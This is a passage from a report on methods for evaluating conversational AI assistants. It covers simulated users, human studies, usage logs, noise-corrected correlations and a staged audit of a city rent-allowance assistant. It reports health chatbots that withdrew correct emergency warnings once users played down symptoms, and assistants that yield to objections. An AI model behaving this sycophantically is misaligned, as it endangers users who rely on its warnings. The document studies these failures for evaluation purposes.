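In a sycophancy test, the simulated user has to object when a real user would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5 per cent of the time after a challenge and 8.2 per cent after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases.

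Luna's reactions depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant challenged it, Luna pushed back 21 per cent of the time if a judge model considered the challenge correct, and 49 per cent if the judge considered it wrong. Real users pushed back 19 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same person, refuted it.

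More of Luna's objections are justified than real people's, so an assistant that gives way to every objection would look better with Luna than with real people. Two other simulators, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, were about as sensitive as real users to whether the assistant had disagreed, but they objected much more often, in 43.4 and 50.0 per cent of replies to a challenge. Simulators also rarely left the conversation, whereas real users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement.

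The size of Luna's gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the assistant had misread its request, and counting all such replies as pushback would close the gap. Language models did all the labelling under Huang's definition of pushback, and there were no human labels to check theirs against.

### Simulated readers of hedged answers

A simulated reader would be useful for testing hedges, because studies like *Rel-A.I.* need new participants for every change of wording. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave openly available models the 90 questions from *Rel-A.I.* and compared their choices with those of its 50 participants. On college mathematics, people relied on firmly worded answers 90.1 per cent of the time and on weakly worded ones 14.6 per cent. The corresponding figures were 5.2 and 0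 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, and 94.8 and 83.3 per cent for Phi-3.5 mini.

In a second version of the test, the researchers read the models' choices from option probabilities. The closest model, Mistral Small, was still off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that two human studies of the original size would differ by about 3.5 points.

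Qwen2.5 72B did put the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The model might help an auditor guess which hedges people will heed most, but not how many people will heed them. All the models tested are now old, and the researchers had to guess which phrase had accompanied which question because the original study hadn't published the pairings.

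### Using simulation to find faults

Simulated users are more convincing for finding failures than for counting them. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots, for hearing support in South Africa, diabetes coaching in Kenya and respiratory screening in India. Each simulated user had a persona, which set lasting traits such as language, budget and patience, and a scenario, which set the reason for messaging the chatbot. One persona was a Kenyan woman who can't afford the brown rice the chatbot recommends and objects in a mixture of Swahili and English.

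Local staff compared the simulated conversations with real ones and asked for changes until they found the simulations representative. Because simulated users are too cooperative by default, the researchers wrote resistance into the scenarios. In conversations of up to ten exchanges, a user might play down a symptom, say the clinic is too far away, or claim to have read that it's nothing serious.

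The chatbots correctly identified emergencies at first but often withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptoms. One user who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, then added that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that this could be normal. In Kenya, the chatbots initially kept the warning in two of nine such scenarios, and after several rounds of changes they kept it in all nine.

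Some of the faults were in the software around the model. In one conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, and the session closed when the user sent a polite reply. Testing only the model, whether with multiple-choice or open-ended questions, could not have revealed this fault.

One conversation is enough to show that such a fault exists, provided that a real user could plausibly have written the same messages. The evidence for the reported improvements is weaker. The team added scenarios between rounds, so the scores aren't directly comparable. In Kenya, details from one simulated conversation leaked into the next until the final round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both simulated the users and graded the conversations. Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, the company behind the tool.

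The fixes were also incomplete. In a case of suspected meningitis in South Africa, the revised chatbot stopped reassuring the parent but never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. Still, Mittal and colleagues say each round took a few hours, whereas manual testing would have taken weeks. That makes it practical to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

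### People and records of real use

Using human participants removes most of the doubt about whether the user's messages are realistic, but participants may still behave differently from people with a real problem. The participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial weren't ill, and those in the τ-Bench studies had no real order to return. Waiting for real cases would sometimes be unethical, for example when testing whether an assistant would prevent a parent from giving a baby something poisonous.

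Cost also keeps samples small. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people to collect three conversations per task with one agent. Detecting the two-point gap between A and B would take about 12,000 conversations in total, even with perfect grading. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

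Records of real use avoid role-play. Hong and colleagues built UXBench from more than 70,000 interactions with the Chinese assistant, shared with users' consent. Users who consent may differ from those who don't, and someone writing about a crisis may be especially reluctant to share it. The researchers also removed conversations with violent, sexual or otherwise harmful content, so the benchmark is a poor guide to the most dangerous cases.

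Users rarely gave explicit feedback, pressing the dislike button only 65 times in 40,000 sampled conversations. The researchers therefore also inferred dissatisfaction from what users did next, such as repeating a question (10,337 cases) or rephrasing it (4,773). They also counted messages sent too soon for the user to have read the reply (within 15 seconds for a 100-character reply). These signals are plentiful but ambiguous. A user may rephrase a question because the first reply clarified what they wanted to know.

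A log records a user's reaction only to the reply they received. To score new replies, Hong and colleagues use a reward model trained on user feedback, which predicted reactions correctly 77.2 per cent of the time. So even a benchmark built from real feedback needs an automatic judge to compare new assistants.

Users may also like replies that don't serve them well. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy. A mother who wants to stir honey into her baby's porridge might well give a thumbs-up to an assistant that says she can, and her rating would count as a success in the log.

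### Noise and weak correlations

Defenders of multiple choice can use all this noise in their favor. If conversation scores contain a lot of random error, they will correlate weakly with multiple-choice scores even when the qualities behind the two are closely related. Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor, also published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = r/√(r1 × r2)

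Here r is the observed correlation, and r1 and r2 measure how consistent each test's scores are, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for scores that repeat exactly. The formula treats each score as a true value plus random error. Errors unrelated to anything else spread out the scores without making the two tests' scores vary together more, so they pull the correlation toward zero.

Suppose that multiple-choice and conversation scores correlate at 0.5 across assistants, and that their consistencies are 0.8 and 0.5:

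0.5/√(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5/0.632 ≈ 0.79

The corrected correlation is close to the 0.8 that defenders of multiple choice count as a success, so the observed 0.5 doesn't prove that multiple choice is a poor proxy. This is the defenders' strongest reply, and critics who report a weak correlation without reporting how consistent both measures are haven't answered it.

Noise can't explain every weak result, though. In Contreras's questionnaire study, correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the correlation from 0.09 to at most about 0.16.

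The correction can also mislead because it removes only random error. If a judge always favors longer answers, its scores are consistent, so the formula counts that bias as part of the quality being measured. If the two tests share an error, for instance because the same judge grades both, the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction raises it further.

The answer also depends on which kind of consistency the auditor uses. A judge's scores might have a consistency of 0.95 when it grades the same transcripts twice, but only 0.5 when it grades fresh conversations with the same assistants. Using 0.95 instead of 0.5 in the example would lower the corrected correlation from 0.79 to 0.57. For a claim about how assistants generally behave, the auditor needs the figure from fresh conversations, because an assistant's replies can vary greatly between runs, as Claude's did when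 EMPATH tested its crisis referrals.

Small samples add more uncertainty. With 20 assistants, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. Dividing by 0.632 widens the interval to 0.12 to 1.22, although no correlation can exceed 1.

A hospital also has to choose using multiple-choice scores that contain error. To estimate how well those scores predict true quality in conversation, it should correct only for the noise in the conversation scores, which gives a correlation of 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71.

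### Which claims each method can support

None of these studies compared multiple-choice tests, simulated conversations and real use across a large set of current assistants, so we still don't know whether open-ended tests better predict how assistants perform in real use. Bean and colleagues' trial, which tested three models, came closest, and neither its exam questions nor its simulated patients predicted people's results well. The better argument for open-ended tests is that they can reveal behavior that multiple-choice questions never elicit, such as withdrawing a correct warning. The costs in the table are rough comparisons for testing one assistant.

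| Method | What it observes | Main error | Relative cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice diagnostic | Which listed option the model picks | Leaves out most of what a conversation demands | Lowest | The model recognizes certain facts, or is clearly stronger than another |
| Free response with answer matching | Whether a short answer agrees with a reference answer | Excludes questions with several good answers | Low | The model can state the fact without seeing options |
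| LLM judge on single replies | The content and wording of a reply | Leniency and bias in the judge | Low, plus human checks | Replies meet listed criteria, within a measured error rate |
| Simulated user with an LLM judge | Behavior over a whole conversation | Unrealistic users, plus the judge's errors | Moderate | A particular failure can happen |
| Human study | What people do with the assistant's help | Small samples and role-play | High | How well similar people would do on similar tasks |
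| Records of real use | What users ask and how they react | Ambiguous signals, and approval of bad advice | Low per conversation, but requires consent and privacy protection | Which problems users meet and which replies they dislike |

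## What an audit would need in order to support a claim about dialogue

Suppose a city wants an AI assistant to advise tenants about its rent allowance in English and Somali. Before choosing any tests, the city's auditors have to decide what claim about the assistant they want the audit to support.

### A claim that can fail

"The assistant gives reliable advice" is too vague for any result to contradict it. Before testing starts, the auditors could write this instead:

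> In English and Somali conversations of up to ten exchanges with adults who rent in the city, the assistant makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 100 in each language. A serious error is telling eligible tenants that they don't qualify, giving a deadline later than the real one, or saying that tenants needn't report a change when the rules say they must.

The assistant has to pass in each language separately, so good results in English can't make up for bad ones in Somali. The city could base the limit of ten exchanges on its web-chat records. If tenants have much longer conversations, the claim doesn't cover those conversations. Giving a wrong opening time doesn't count as a serious error, because it is unlikely to make anyone lose their allowance.

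The limit of 1 in 100 is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. At 20,000 conversations a year, it would allow almost 200 serious errors. That might be better or worse than the city's phone line, so the auditors should measure the phone line's error rate too.

An audit needs a separate claim about hedging, because good knowledge of the rules could otherwise hide poor hedging. For example, the claim could be that when the answer depends on something the tenant hasn't said, the assistant asks about it or explains how it affects the answer in at least 90 per cent of such conversations.

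Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark makers define the quality precisely, measure its components separately, and state what the test leaves out. In their review, 78.2 per cent of papers defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Patel and colleagues go further and promise to publish that their position on leaderboards has been refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't bear out its predictions.

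### What to keep multiple choice for

The auditors can still use multiple choice to screen assistants. They could write 400 four-option questions about the allowance in each language and drop any assistant that gets the rules wrong, before paying anyone to talk to it.

Multiple choice is also good for checking whether a new version of an assistant has got worse. Suppose the old version gets 360 of the 400 questions right and the new one gets 348, a drop of 3 percentage points. If the auditors compare only the totals, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, so the drop could be chance. Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive. Suppose the new version gets 18 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 6 right that the old one got wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent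 of the time. The auditors would then have good evidence of a decline and a list of 18 rules to look into.

Official evaluators accept this limited role. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers both multiple-choice and open-ended tests. It calls automated evaluation particularly valuable as a "baseline or screening tool" alongside human review. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Kenya. The British member, then called the AI Safety Institute, had already argued in *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* that open-ended questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do.

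The city's claim also depends on behavior that only a conversation can test. The assistant may have to ask whether a tenant has a second job, stand by a correct deadline when the tenant disputes it, or change its advice when the tenant corrects a date.

### One rule in twelve versions

To find out how much the multiple-choice questions miss, the auditors can test the same content in every combination of format, language and length. The table shows how they might do this for an invented rule that tenants must report a new job within 14 days.

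| Format | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The question, with four possible deadlines | The same question and deadlines, after eight exchanges about the tenant's claim |
| Free response | "How soon do I have to report a new job?" | The same question, after the same eight exchanges |
| Conversation | The tenant asks about a late payment and mentions having started some shifts (two exchanges) | The tenant mentions the shifts only in the sixth message, then objects that a neighbour waited until the end of the year (ten exchanges) |

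That makes six versions in English and six in Somali. Somali speakers should write the Somali versions from the rule itself, because a translation of the English might not sound like something a tenant would type. With 100 rules, the auditors need 1,200 runs for each assistant. The invented results below show the percentage of rules that one assistant handled correctly.

| Format | English, short | English, long | Somali, short | Somali, long |
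|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Options | 92 | 91 | 86 | 85 |
| Free response | 88 | 85 | 79 | 74 |
| Conversation | 81 | 72 | 66 | 45 |

The assistant's score on short English multiple-choice questions falls by 11 points when the format changes to conversation, by 6 when the language changes to Somali, and by 1 when the text is longer. If these losses added up, the assistant would handle 74 per cent of the rules correctly in long Somali conversations. It handles 45 per cent correctly, and the 29-point shortfall is too large to be explained by chance. Auditors who changed only one thing at a time would have missed this shortfall.

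In the long conversations, unlike the short ones, the tenant holds back a fact and then objects. To find out whether the length, the withheld fact or the objection makes the assistant less reliable, the auditors could run some long conversations without the objection.

Every version uses the same rules, so the auditors can also see whether the assistant gets a rule wrong everywhere or only in conversation. Getting it wrong everywhere suggests a gap in its knowledge. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimate how hard each question is. The auditors could use a model of this kind to separate the effects of rule, format, language and length.

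### Do scores follow the quality or the format?

The twelve versions show how one assistant behaves. Finding out whether multiple-choice questions can replace dialogue for ranking assistants requires a much larger study, which a research institute could run once for many cities. Campbell and Fiske's method suits this purpose. It measures several qualities in several ways and presents the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

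Suppose researchers test 40 assistants on knowledge and hedging. In the multiple-choice test of hedging, one option is always "It depends on something the tenant hasn't said", and an assistant scores well if it picks that option only when it is true. In dialogue, benefits advisers rate whether the assistant's wording fits how certain the answer is. The table gives invented correlations across the 40 assistants. The figures in brackets measure how consistent each test's scores are.

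| | Knowledge, options | Hedging, options | Knowledge, dialogue | Hedging, dialogue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge, options | (0.90) | | | |
| Hedging, options | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Knowledge, dialogue | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.75) | |
| Hedging, dialogue | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | (0.70) |

The knowledge scores reflect the quality being tested more than the test format. The two knowledge tests correlate at 0.70 despite their different formats, which is higher than either test's correlation with the hedging test in its own format (0.60 and 0.50).

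The multiple-choice hedging scores reflect the format more than they reflect hedging. They correlate at 0.60 with multiple-choice knowledge scores but at only 0.20 with hedging in dialogue, which is lower than the correlations between tests that share neither quality nor format (0.25 and 0.40). Correcting for noise raises the 0.20 only to 0.20/√(0.85 × 0.70), or about 0.26, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation. The researchers could therefore use multiple-choice questions to rank assistants by their knowledge in conversation, but not by their hedging. If the 0.20 had been 0.70, they could have used the questions for both.

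This comparison needs many assistants. If the true correlations were equal, a gap as large as the one between 0.60 and 0.20 would appear by chance about 2 per cent of the time with 40 assistants, but about a third of the time with ten. A city with five candidate assistants can't do this kind of study, because even if their lettered and dialogue scores correlated at 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99.

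Even a well-established correlation wouldn't prove the city's claim, which is about how often one assistant makes serious errors. In the planning part of the industrial maintenance competition, public and hidden rankings agreed fairly well, but Patel and colleagues report that scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden test.

### How many conversations?

If an assistant makes a serious error in a share p of conversations, and the auditors observe n independent conversations, the chance that they see no serious errors is:

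(1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of conversations contained a serious error, the probability of finding none in 300 conversations would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A higher error rate would make that result even less likely. Auditors who found no serious errors in 300 conversations could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. They couldn't say that it is zero, and they would need 300 conversations in each language.

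A rule that allows no errors often fails good assistants. An assistant with a true serious-error rate of 0.2 per cent, well within the limit, would still fail about 45 per cent of the time by making at least one such error in 300 conversations. Allowing up to three errors in 773 conversations supports the same claim, and this assistant would pass 93 per cent of the time. The auditors have to fix the number of conversations and the number of errors allowed in advance. If they kept adding conversations until the result looked good, the 95 per cent confidence level would no longer hold.

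It would be a mistake to count replies instead of conversations. Three hundred conversations of ten exchanges contain 3,000 replies, but an assistant that misunderstands who lives in the household at the start may give bad advice from then on. Statisticians estimate how many independent replies such a sample is worth with this formula:

effective number = total replies/(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 3,000 replies give about as much information as 811 independent replies.

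Rerunning a few cases many times has the same problem, because the results may hardly vary, as with the simulated patients in the medical trial. If reruns always agreed, ten runs of each of 30 cases would amount to only 30 observations, and finding no errors would show only that the error rate is below about 9.5 per cent. The city therefore needs hundreds of different cases, which it could pick at random from past enquiries. Bean and colleagues found random selection in only 17.1 per cent of the AI benchmarks they reviewed.

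The calculation also assumes that the auditors notice every serious error. If they catch only 80 per cent, finding none in 300 conversations supports a limit of about 1.24 per cent, not 1 per cent. If an LLM judge caught only 61.5 per cent, the rate at which the best judge in UXBench caught bad replies, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent. Benefits advisers should therefore read every conversation in the main sample. They will miss some errors too, and the auditors can estimate how many by adding unmarked transcripts with known mistakes.

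### What regulators and developers already provide

AI companies may already have done some of the city's work under existing rules. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the EU's code as "a voluntary tool" and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its signatories. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign it must run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid (the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducible. The evaluations must include open-ended testing and match the context in which providers expect people to use the model. Providers must also give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

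These would be good requirements for the city's audit too, but the code applies them to different dangers. Every signatory must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The definition of manipulation mentions multi-turn interactions, but wrong advice about a rent allowance isn't on the list. A company could comply fully without producing any evidence for the city's claim.

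The International Network's guidance is more useful because it is for outside evaluators. It recommends making test conditions close to real use, calculating how many items the test needs, running a small trial first, and checking LLM judges against human graders. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. But it states that "the interpretation of results is also not in scope", and it leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The auditors would get good instructions for scoring and generalisation, but less help with extrapolation, the step in Kane's chain that the city's claim depends on most.

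NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from January 2026. It says that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may still be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. The city might get more from another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), which describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. Both drafts are voluntary guidance.

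Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the developer's own report on the model, discusses single-turn and multi-turn safety tests separately. The new model gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single messages than Claude Opus 5 did, and the decline was mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Results on mental health were about the same. An auditor who used only single messages to look for a decline would have concentrated on drugs and might have missed the decline in conversations about surveillance.

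Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes an automated audit of the model's behavior across thousands of simulated scenarios, and acknowledges that the company's testing "still has limits". Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Announcements*. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's statement that the underlying model did as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures. That is reassuring about the model in general, but the city needs to know how often its own assistant, with its own instructions and documents, makes errors when tenants write in Somali.

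### Is such an audit too slow and expensive?

If each participant took 15 minutes, 300 conversations in each language would take 150 hours. Two advisers who each spent five minutes on every transcript would need another 100 hours. The larger design, with 773 conversations in each language, would take about 640 hours in total, including the advisers' time. Bilingual advisers may be hard to find, and the audit would delay access for tenants who could have used a good assistant.

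The pace of releases is a more serious problem. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. A three-month audit might give the city precise results for a version it no longer wanted to use.

The city can reduce the cost by testing in stages and making a stronger claim only when it has the evidence for it.

| Stage | Test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 400 lettered questions in each language | The assistant recognizes most of the rules |
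| 2. Fault-finding | 60 simulated tenants in each language, some of whom object or leave things out | Advisers found and fixed these particular faults |
| 3. Main sample | 300 or 773 new cases in each language, with real participants | The rate of serious errors is below 1 per cent in conversations like these |
| 4. Limited release | Advisers read a random sample of real conversations every week | The error rate in actual use, for as long as the checks continue |

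Weak candidates drop out in the first two stages, so the city may need to pay for the third only once. The city can't count the fault-finding conversations toward the main sample, because the developers will have adjusted the assistant to handle them. The International Network similarly advises evaluators to keep the data they use for adjustments separate from the data they use for final results.

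After an update, the auditors could repeat the lettered questions and hold 60 new conversations in each language with real participants. If they found no serious errors, they could say only that the rate of such errors was below about 5 per cent. The city would have to either stay with the version it had tested or withdraw the 1 per cent claim until it had repeated the main sample. Cost is a good reason not to demand a full audit of every version, but it doesn't justify making the 1 per cent claim without one.

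### Reporting multiple-choice results alone

An auditor who can afford only the first stage can still publish something useful. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that every claim state the level at which the evidence was collected: the model, single responses, interactions or deployment. Lettered questions provide evidence about responses under fixed conditions, and the report should stop there. For the city's assistant, it might read:

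> In October 2026, the auditors gave this version of the assistant 400 four-option questions about the rent allowance in English and 400 in Somali. It answered 92 per cent correctly in English (95 per cent interval 89 to 94) and 86 per cent in Somali (82 to 89), so it recognizes most of the rules when it can see the possible answers. The auditors did not test it in conversation, so they do not know how often it would give tenants harmful advice, ask for missing facts, keep to a correct answer when a tenant objects, or make its doubts clear. These results justify testing this version in conversation, but not offering it to tenants yet.
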